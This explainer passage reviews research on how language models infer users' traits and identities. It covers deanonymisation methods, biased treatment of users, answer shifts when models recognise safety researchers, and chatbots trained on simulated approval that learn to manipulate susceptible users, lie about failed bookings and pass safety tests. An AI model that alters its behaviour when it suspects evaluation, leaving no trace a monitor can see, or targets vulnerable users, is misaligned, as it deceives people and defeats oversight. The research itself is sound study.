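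Later studies checked models' guesses against what people said about themselves. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles. Zaman and Garimella took the histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users, removed messages in which users described themselves, and gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

| Trait | Reddit comments, GPT-4 | Dating profiles, GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT histories, Llama 3.3 |
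|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 86% | 0.76 |
| Location | 86% | not tested | 0.86 (country) |
| Education | 68% | 79% | 0.78 (212 Indian users) |
| Age | 78% | 66% | 0.51 |

The last column gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A model gets a high score for a group if it identifies most of the group's members and is usually right when it assigns someone to that group. The columns aren't directly comparable, because the studies also divided the traits differently. For age, GPT-3.5 only had to predict whether someone was over 30, while Llama had to choose among four age brackets.

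These figures mean little without knowing how common each answer is. GPT-3.5 identified 67% of sexual orientations correctly, but always guessing "straight" would have been right 93% of the time. It beat always guessing the most common answer by 13 percentage points for age and 36 for gender. Llama's score for country is far above the 0.26 it would have got by always naming the most common country. But some users' countries may have been easy to infer. The filter looked for self-descriptions rather than place names, so a question about restaurants in Lagos could have stayed in, and most Brazilians wrote in Portuguese.

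A small part of someone's writing can reveal much of this information. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o infer the age and sex of 208 Reddit users and cite the posts behind each guess. It was right about 85% of the time and typically cited about 3% of the user's posts. From those posts alone, a model could infer the trait 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Deleting a few revealing posts would therefore make these traits harder to infer, but the rest of the user's history also helps reveal them.

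Removing obvious identifiers only partly prevents these inferences. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, dates, organisations and similar details. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool worked best on comments that stated the trait outright. It lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only about 8 points on comments where human readers had found the trait hardest to infer.

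### From traits to a name

A person can be identified from behaviour that involves no words. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained a transformer to turn chess games into vectors, so that games by the same player end up close together. The method identifies an unknown player by comparing the vector for that player's games with those of known players. With 100 games from each candidate, it picked the right player out of thousands 98% of the time. It was still right 86% of the time when the first 15 moves of every game, which often follow a memorised opening, were hidden, so players can be recognised by their later decisions as well as by the openings they have learned.

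That method needs a list of candidates and samples from each. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, use language models to do something similar with ordinary text. Their method works in four steps:

1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. The software turns the summaries into vectors and finds the accounts closest to the person in question.
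3. A model reads the best 100 candidates and picks one, or none.
4. A stronger model checks the match and states how confident it is, so that the attacker can discard doubtful cases.

Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, among about 89,000 active users. When the confidence threshold was set so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct, the method found 45% of the right accounts. An older technique, which compares lists of attributes such as city and employer, found 0.1%. At a looser threshold, where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, the method found 68% of the right accounts among 1,000 candidates and still found 55% among 89,000.

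The researchers needed known matches, so they used people who had publicly linked their two profiles, and then removed the links. People who hide their identity probably reveal less. In a harder test, the method had to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum to the same users' comments in more specialised ones. It found only 2.8% of the matches at the 99% threshold, but did much better with people who discussed many of the same films in both places.

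The newest models can sometimes name the author of a single text without a list of candidates or a web search. Desai and colleagues asked them who had written 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

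Whether a model can identify an author from their writing depends heavily on who the author is. Before seeing any text, Fable 5.2 rated how familiar it was with each reviewer's name. It then identified 76% of the reviews by people it had rated most familiar, and none of those by people it had rated unknown. On Reddit, it named the writers of 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, compared with 2% for users with none. So a model may recognise a prolific writer from one message, which can change how it treats them, but it would infer only traits from the same message by almost anyone else.

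These results partly depend on content rather than style. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw only five keywords describing each of 34 new papers and named two researchers who worked on the subject, at least one was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When Opus read the full text and named an author, it was right 76% of the time. Rewriting a text in different words removes much of the style but keeps the content. For anonymous reviews from another set, rewriting cut the accuracy of two models from about 41% to 15%, but for papers it cut Opus's accuracy only from 35% to 31%. Style seems to matter a good deal for identifying reviewers, while models identify paper authors mainly from the content.

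Open-weight models are much weaker at this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named 5% of the conference reviewers. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) likewise found that open models could not attribute texts given only the candidates' names, but improved when also given writing samples or descriptions of each author's style.

### How the guess changes during a conversation

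A model's early guesses about a user may be right for one trait and wrong for another. Zaman and Garimella gave Llama the first 5% of each user's messages, then the first 10%, and so on, and recorded when its guess for each trait became correct and stayed correct. The median was 5%, the smallest share they tested, for gender and country, and 70% for age. These medians exclude users whom the model never got right, so they show how early the successful guesses came, not how early the model identifies a typical user's traits.

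The model also took longer to infer gender for women, with a median of 20% compared with 5% for men. One explanation is that it assumes the user is a man until it sees evidence otherwise.

Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, shows this effect in single messages. When the user asks a neutral question, a probe of the model's activations gives a probability of 0.94 that the user is male. Adding "as a dad of three" raises this to 0.996, while "as a mum of three" lowers it only to about 0.5. The two phrases are equally strong evidence. A probability of 0.94 means odds of about 16 to 1, which the first phrase multiplies by about 16 and the second divides by about 16, leaving them even. These changes match Bayesian updating from a lopsided prior that nobody chose.

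In the same model, emojis affected the gender estimate even more than such statements did. Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the estimated level of education, and "five-star" raised the estimated social class much more readily than "cheapest" lowered it. British spelling had almost no effect on any trait. The model is small, and larger ones may respond to these cues differently.

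This model's estimate of the user's age group also changed when an adult took over a child's conversation. It changed at once if the adult announced the switch, and usually within about two exchanges if not. This is helpful when a parent takes over the keyboard, but it also means that one unusual message can shift the estimate when the user hasn't changed.

### Default assumptions and stereotyped errors

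The mistakes in inferring users' traits from their ChatGPT histories follow a pattern. Llama 3.3 classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed only 53% of the Pakistani users in Pakistan, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. In 113 of the 124 cases where it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of Llama's explanations for its guesses. They found that it treated technical questions as signs of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American and modern interests as a sign of youth. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but here the errors fit the explanations. The same rules of thumb also produce many correct guesses, since most of the men in the study were identified correctly. Average accuracy therefore doesn't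 show whom the model tends to get wrong, such as a female programmer in Lahore.

Language models can mistake a teenager for an adult when the teenager writes formally. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. Claude Fable 5 matched it to the right person in 33 of 36 attempts, but DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42, although its stated confidence averaged 88% across the three answers. When the models had to estimate the age without a list to choose from, even Fable 5 came within three years of the truth only about a quarter of the time. Lee used only three texts and deliberately chose ones that run against the stereotype, so the experiment shows what kind of error to expect but not how common it is.

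For five of the six models, stated confidence did not rise with accuracy. Confidence was much more informative when models named authors. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%. A model may be able to detect whether it was trained on a lot of someone's writing, but have no comparable way to detect that a teenager wrote a formal sentence.

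### Training that rewards knowing the user

So far, the ability to infer traits has been a by-product of learning to predict text. Some training methods reward it directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback fits one reward model, r, to everybody's judgements. If half of the users prefer an answer about cats and the other half one about dogs, no single ranking of the two can be right for more than half of them. A personalised reward model adds a variable, z, that describes the user:

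P(user prefers answer A to B) = σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

For example, if A's reward for this user is 2 higher than B's, the model predicts that the user will choose A with probability 0.88.

Nobody labels z, so the system has to infer it from c, the user's past choices. *Variational preference learning*, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with an encoder that reads pairs of answers the user accepted and rejected. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over vectors, q(z | c), rather than a single vector, because a few choices can fit several kinds of user. Training then increases

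E[log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z))] − β · KL(q(z | c), p(z))

where A is the answer that the user preferred. The first term rewards predicting the user's choices. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to keep the encoder's output close to a standard distribution, p(z), unless the choices give it a good reason to depart from it.

Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS) makes z a short text instead. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to write a summary of the user and a reward model to predict the user's choices from it. Training alternates between the two models. The summariser receives a reward of log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)) after each complete summary, so it is rewarded only for summaries that help to predict what the user will prefer. A typical summary before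 training is that the user prefers short, factual information, whereas after training it is that the user wants to know about cats.

The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred answer. In the first test, simulated users prefer cats or dogs. The second uses the same trained models with users who prefer birds or rabbits. In the third, users value either helpfulness or honesty.

| Method | Cats or dogs | Birds or rabbits | Helpfulness or honesty |
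|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for all | 44% | 50% | 58% |
| Variational preference learning | 100% | 45% | 58% |
| Past choices placed in the prompt | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| PLUS | 100% | 94% | 69% |
| Told the user's true preference | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The latent vector separated cat lovers from dog lovers perfectly but was useless for new animals. This suggests it had learned to tell two known groups apart, whereas the summariser had learned to look for whatever the user likes. PLUS had a smaller advantage with real people. On conversations from a survey of users in 75 countries, it predicted 62.9% of choices, compared with 59.8% for a single reward model and 60.4% for variational preference learning.

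This resembles LILI's encoder and decoder, because z is judged only by how well it predicts what comes next. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, poses a similar problem across sessions. Each simulated user has a stable habit of leaving something ambiguous and resolving it the same way, so the assistant has to learn the habit from earlier tasks and apply it to a new one.

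Variational preference learning and PLUS differ from LILI mainly in that they treat the user's preferences as fixed and only predict them. They therefore create no incentive to change the user, although a developer could use their predictions as the reward in training that accounts for future interactions.

A third approach rewards the model for finding things out. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, add a bonus whenever a conversation improves a separate model's guess about the user. In its simplest form, the bonus for a turn is

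pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

where pₜ is the probability that the guess assigns to the user's true type before turn t. If one question raises it from 0.25 to 0.6 and the next raises it to 0.9, the bonuses are 0.35 and 0.3. They always add up to the total improvement, so the model gains nothing by dragging out the conversation. The method improved personalised recommendations and lessons for simulated users, whose types the researchers knew. The model learns to ask revealing questions, much as the kitchen robot left the distinctive ingredients to its partner.

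This bonus depends on the user's true type, which matters because a bonus for certainty alone would also reward the model for talking the user into a predictable answer, much as SILI's stability reward encourages an agent to keep its partner's strategy the same.

A model does not need special training to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to find out where the user lived and their age and sex. GPT-4 also simulated the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59% of the time.

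### Guessing who is under 18

*Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that ChatGPT now uses to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The system draws on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes over time. If it classes an account as a minor's, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent role play. OpenAI says it chooses the more restricted version when it is unsure. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age through an outside company, for instance with a selfie.

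This is type-based inference with only two types and a fixed set of rules for each. A separate system makes the estimate from account data as well as behaviour, so tests in which a chatbot guesses ages from text don't measure that system's accuracy.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI can lower that share by requiring stronger evidence before it treats someone as an adult, but then it will restrict more adults by mistake. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10% of users are minors and that the system wrongly flags 5% of adults. If it also misses 12% of minors, as reported, it restricts 88 minors and 45 adults out of every 1,000 users. About a third of the people it restricts are then adults, and 12 minors still get the adult version.

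## How a model's answers change when it recognises the user

OpenAI designed ChatGPT to restrict content for users it takes to be minors. Zhong and colleagues looked for changes that nobody designed, by giving Anthropic's Claude the same questions from 280 different users. They chose questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking. Claude's answers changed slightly for well-known people in AI, and considerably for a few of them.

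### The same questions from 280 people

The 280 identities form four groups of 70.

| Group | Example | Background given to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known AI people | Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI, an AI safety institute |
| Their invented colleagues | Kyle Joffrion | MIRI |
| General population (invented) | Kyle Joffrion | student |
| Famous people outside AI | Christian Klien | racing driver |

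The invented colleagues, or "affiliation twins", separate the effect of a known name from that of a known employer. Yudkowsky and the Joffrion at MIRI share an employer, so a consistent difference in the model's answers to them comes from the name. A difference between its answers to the two Joffrions comes from the employer, since they share a name. The famous people outside AI show whether fame alone affects the answers.

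The researchers supplied each identity through Claude Code, using the account's e-mail address, a folder named after the user and a memory file with the user's name and background. When asked what it knew about the user, Claude recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people, although it sometimes added that it wasn't sure the user was that person.

There were four tasks, with about 100 items each:

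- *Predicting its own behaviour.* Claude reads a dilemma. In one, it is handing out food vouchers when a starving person who is not on the list asks for one. Claude says whether it would issue the voucher, then how confident it is that it would really act that way.
- *Estimating its ability.* Claude sees a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and estimates its chance of solving it without trying.
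- *Grading.* Claude scores an assistant's answer from 1 to 10.
- *Borderline requests.* Claude responds to requests that sound risky but often have a harmless answer. Another model, which doesn't know who the user is, judges whether Claude refused, gave real help or treated the user with suspicion.

Every identity received the same items. A person's shift is their average result minus the general population's average, so a shift of zero means Claude treated them like an ordinary user.

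### Small averages and large individual shifts

When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude's confidence that it would act as it said fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, and its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 percentage points when asked how confident it was in its own behaviour and by 10 on borderline requests. These average differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

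The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the employer and the name contributed. Claude's confidence in its own behaviour barely changed with famous actors and athletes, so fame alone did not produce the shifts.

For a few people, the shifts were much larger than average. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and the share of trials in which Claude reasoned rose by 25 percentage points. The standard deviation of average confidence across ordinary users is about 0.6 points, so Askell's shift is nearly eight standard deviations. Chance would not produce a shift that large, even for the most extreme of 280 people. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities, but they took the top five places and eight of the top ten when identities were ranked by overall size of shift.

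On borderline requests, Claude refused well-known people in AI about as often as anyone else, but its tone varied from person to person. Its answers to the linguist Emily Bender were suspicious 14 percentage points more often than its answers to ordinary users, and gave real help 13 points less often. With about 100 requests per person, chance alone gives the suspicion rate a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Many of the smaller shifts in suspicion may therefore be noise, but a 14-point shift is hard to explain by chance. Zhong and colleagues stress that these shifts reflect how the model reacts to a name, and found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

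### Other models react to other people

The researchers then compared Askell with two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary Gmail users on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Of the 24 models, 22 gave lower confidence to Askell than to the Gmail users, and 21 or 22 gave lower grades, depending on how the researchers presented the answer to be graded. After correction for the number of models tested, the drop in confidence was significant in 16 models and the drop in grades in 12 or 13. No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction. The shifts were not consistently larger or smaller in newer models.

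The test included Askell because she had one of the largest effects on Claude, so it may miss people who have larger effects on other models. A full run on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, supports this concern, since Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect and Askell ranked 45th. The averages resembled Claude's, with confidence down by 1.4 to 1.6 points and grades by 0.05 to 0.08, and people in AI safety again took eight of the top ten places.

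Angel Diaz, an invented employee of the safety organisation Redwood Research, ranked second with GLM-5.2 but 37th with Claude. GLM-5.2 had no prior information about Diaz, so the employer's name may have had a large effect, although one invented person is weak evidence. The tendency carries over between models much better than the ranking of individuals does.

### Why written reasoning seldom reveals the effect

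Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of trouble. Zhong and colleagues had another model search 14,066 of Claude's runs from the people with the most extreme shifts. Claude's reasoning mentioned who the user was in 0.84% of runs and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. The researchers could read only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

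They also repeated the behaviour task with reasoning switched off, which gives more direct evidence. The table shows the shift in Claude's confidence, in percentage points. The last row covers 32 invented employees of leading AI companies who, according to their memory file, tested AI models for misaligned behaviour.

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known AI people | −1.4 | −1.2 |
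| Amanda Askell | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| Invented employees who test AI models | −3.8 | −1.7 |

Most of the effect of a known name remains when Claude writes no reasoning. The name can therefore change the answer without leaving a trace in the reasoning for a monitor to find. The effect of a stated job depends much more on reasoning. For some of those invented employees, Claude considered that it might be in a test in 48% of its responses, and more than half of the average shift disappeared when it could not reason.

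Older models mentioned the user far more often. In the 24-model comparison, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The rate is below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models and has also fallen in the GLM and DeepSeek families. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception, at 63%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 almost never mention the user, but their answers still change significantly.

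### How much the study can show

A drop of 1.4 points, say from 80% to 78.6%, is too small for any user to notice. The average also doesn't apply to people in AI generally, because the researchers picked the well-known AI people by hand and deliberately included many safety researchers.

Two of the four tasks record only Claude's predictions about itself. The study did not check these predictions against Claude's later behaviour, so the lower confidence could be more accurate. The other two tasks, grading and responding to requests, measure actual behaviour, but each test was a single short exchange.

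The researchers ran a small pilot and scaled up only the tasks in which identity made a difference. The tasks they dropped tended to have objective answers that Claude usually got right. One asked the model to judge whether transcripts showed reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the job as intended. The results therefore show that identity can affect judgement calls, but not that it affects most of a model's work. Clearer criteria also helped in grading. Telling Claude to be objective only narrowed the gap, while three of four detailed marking schemes closed it.

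### Unequal answers for ordinary users

Models know too little about most people to react to their names in this way, but they can infer an ordinary user's sex, age or nationality. Researchers first looked for unequal treatment by changing names. For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers job applications with either Black-sounding or White-sounding names. Later researchers gave language models pairs of cases that differed only in a name or a stated trait. According to Kearney, Binns and Gal in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), these tests found racial, gender and age bias in tasks from hiring to housing, and encouraged developers to reduce it.

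A second line of tests describes the user instead of a person in the case. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did worse on questions about common misconceptions when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. Claude also withheld answers from some users that it gave to others, refusing almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending, and some imitated broken English. These models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies were partly caricatures.

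Kearney and colleagues used real conversations instead of biographies, adding the same questions to the end of 8,011 chats by 1,396 people who had reported their age, sex and ethnicity. The questions, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor, should have the same answers for everyone. In some subject areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave significantly different answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor about the same symptoms. Differences averaged over many questions could be much smaller, and the gap in suggested salaries was never much more than $400.

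Two features of this study make the results harder to interpret. For the medical and legal topics, the researchers chose the questions that each model was least sure about, where a slight cue can change the answer. Also, most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the comparison by race is partly a comparison by region.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, limited the comparison to Americans. They drew on Kearney and colleagues' questions about health, salaries and law, and signalled race by first name, dialect, earlier chats or a direct statement. Across 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2, names and earlier chats made almost no difference, on average, between the answers given to Black and White users. Dialect and direct statements often did make a difference,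 but not always in the same direction. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results. The result from a single cue would have differed from the result given by most cues about a third of the time for race, and a little under a quarter of the time for gender.

A cue can also change a model's answer even when the model doesn't infer the user's group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it recognised Black users 99% of the time from a direct statement, about 10% from dialect and less than 2% from earlier chats. OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black. Dialect still changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers, so OLMo 2 must have been responding to the wording itself.

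In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) measured how much the wording of a request affects the quality of the response. They used a language model to translate Chinese users' requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models. Each one-step improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-step scale, raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. Using a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. Clear content and correct spelling and punctuation mattered most, so the models may have understood those requests better. If so, asking a clarifying question could help, though it would not help if a model were stereotyping the user.

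There is some evidence that the group a model infers also matters. In seven of Tonneau and colleagues' nine combinations, the model's guess at the user's race helped predict its answer, even after controlling for the race the prompt signalled and the complexity of the text. GPT-5.2's suggested salaries differed by about $1,200 between users it took to be Black and users it took to be White. This is a correlation, and the model guessed the user's race in response to a separate question, so it may not have used the same guess when giving advice.

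Stating one's demographic group can change a model's answers in ways that implying it does not. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open-weight models to complete ordinary sentences from Wikipedia. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but not when the instructions were in African American English.

Even purely technical answers can change when a model is told about the user. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems along with a description of the developer's nationality, gender and experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell by an average of 1.54 points compared with prompts without a description. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did better with each of the 18 descriptions, by 3.4 to 5.7%. This improvement may come from having any description in the prompt,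 and because all groups shared it, it isn't evidence of favouritism towards one of them. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their ordinary users a name and a background too.

### When different treatment is appropriate

A model can treat people fairly without giving them identical answers. Diet advice that suits most people can harm someone with an eating disorder, but refusing to discuss diets with anyone would fail people with ordinary questions. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, with and without a short profile of the user. When the profile disclosed an eating disorder, the models' safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100.

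The same experiment also found differences that are much harder to defend. Gemma's and GLM's responses to users with a high body mass index scored about 15 points lower than their responses to users with a low one, and Qwen's scored 25 points lower. Men, Black users and Asian users also received slightly less safe responses. People of any size can have an eating disorder, and all these questions came from a forum for people affected by one. Some extra caution with underweight users makes sense, because losing more weight is more dangerous for them, but the models seem to have treated thinness as a sign of illness and so gave less protection to others who probably needed it. Another model, Claude, assigned the scores. In a sample, it agreed with a clinician on 74% of the ratings and underestimated the risk more often than it overestimated it.

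A useful way to judge whether a model should adapt its answer to a user's trait is to check whether the trait changes the right answer. An eating disorder changes which advice is safe, and a user's expertise changes which explanation is clear. But Claude's chance of solving a mathematics problem does not depend on who asks for an estimate. Giving AI researchers a more careful estimate would mean giving everyone else a less careful one.

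### What follows for safety tests

Developers often test a model's safety with scenarios about made-up people and companies. A model could pass all these tests and still behave differently when it recognises a particular official, executive or researcher. The shifts that Zhong and colleagues found are mild. They did not find models manipulating powerful people or deliberately doing badly when they recognise someone who evaluates them, but they point out that tests with made-up people could miss such worse behaviour.

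Giving an invented user an impressive job does not solve this, because it makes Claude more likely to consider that it is being tested, and the resulting shift in its answers depends more on reasoning than the shift caused by a real name. A better test is to give the model the same items with a real name, an invented colleague and an ordinary user, then compare the answers. The results have to be reported for each person, because an average shift of 1.4 points can conceal an individual shift of 5.0. The test also has to be repeated for each model, because the people who most affect Claude's answers are not the ones who most affect GLM-5.2's.

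The tester's identity can also distort results. A well-known safety researcher who tests Claude through Claude Code while logged in to a personal account may see a more hesitant model than the public does. Connecting to the model directly, as Desai and colleagues did, avoids this.

For tests of ordinary groups, Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people really give and reporting the result for each one separately. They also recommend checking what else each cue changes. Earlier chats, for instance, give clues about who the user is, but they also make the prompt longer and harder to read. A tester who ignores this may mistake an effect of the text for an effect of the user's apparent identity.

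## How a model of the user turns into tailored influence

Claude gained nothing from the shifts that Zhong and colleagues measured. A model has an incentive to fit its replies to one person's weaknesses only if training rewards it. Training on users' approval can reward this without anyone intending it.

### From a guess about the user to a choice of reply

Four steps lead from an inferred trait to tailored influence, and each depends on what training rewards.

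1. The model infers a trait of the user. Predicting text already teaches models to do this, but approval strengthens the habit only if different users approve of different replies.
2. The model predicts which reply such a person will approve of. To learn this, it needs feedback from people about whom it has some information.
3. The model gives that reply. Training has to score the approval itself, rather than whether the reply did the person any good. The model also has to produce such a reply occasionally by chance, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries.
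4. The model learns from the result. The user's reaction has to feed into further training, or at least into the rest of the conversation.

Suppose a manipulative reply earns 1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, while an honest reply earns 0.5 from everyone. If the user is susceptible with probability p, manipulation earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is more than the honest reply's 0.5 only if p is above 0.75, or odds of more than 3 to 1.

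If 2% of users are susceptible, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 49. To reach odds of 3 to 1, the model needs evidence that favours susceptibility by about 3 × 49 = 147 to 1. Three independent hints would be enough if each were 5.3 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. A model that can't tell users apart does best by being honest, since manipulating everyone would earn −0.96. With good enough inference, it can do better by manipulating only the users who are likely to be susceptible.

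The developer might not notice, because even with perfect inference the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.51, which looks like a slight improvement in user satisfaction.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this process in language models. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

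| Situation | What won approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user feels tempted by drink, theft or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
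| A user raises a political topic | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

In these first tests, harmful replies could win approval from every user. The researchers then changed the first situation to include users who disapproved of such replies. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which hinted that the person either was gullible and relied on the chatbot or made independent decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

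The profiles made it easy to infer which users were susceptible, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half of the users susceptible. With only subtle hints in the users' messages, the chatbot struggled to tell users apart from one message but managed with two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to find out by talking, and it then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. These tests don't show that the chatbot could find a 2% minority through conversation alone, because when half of the users are susceptible, evidence of 3 to 1 is enough in the example above.

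In another version, the user profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the susceptible users even faster than when the profiles hinted at gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful. The result also shows that the chatbot can target people without understanding human weakness, as long as it has a cue that predicts approval. A developer who hid sensitive traits from the model could easily miss such a cue.

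The researchers tried two main remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

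Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cue that set off the harmful behaviour. When the researchers let the chatbot reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

These experiments show that targeting can emerge, but they don't measure how often it would with real people. The researchers' prompts determined what the simulated users liked, and the booking tool failed every time. The conversations had only one or two rounds. When they had up to ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had, rather than cultivating new ones as a patient game-playing agent might.

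### What later experiments changed

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four situations and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were susceptible. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to susceptible users than to others, then calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size, which can range from −1 to 1.

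Larger models targeted susceptible users less when users talked to a therapist chatbot about their temptations (−0.84), but more when users asked a general chatbot for advice or discussed politics (0.81 and 0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed the advice task step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the therapist task's only when they also described susceptible users as vulnerable and removed differences in writing style.

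Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting and exploiting a tone that seeks approval. This fits the favourite-colour result, where an innocent-looking cue led to faster targeting than a description of someone as gullible.

The protection in the therapist task came from safety training rather than model size. Two models with 7 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots. The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from replies it already gave fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked extreme cases from a large pool of conversations, so a rare harmful reply could have more influence on training.

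Williams and colleagues had no real users, but they pointed to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which reported that feedback training made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, one of Williams's co-authors, later re-examined that study for ICLR Blogposts in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In one task, a model answered questions about a story, but the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed. The model that scored the answers was not given the story. With full stories, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. Chandna and colleagues reran only one version of the task and did not repeat the trials with people.

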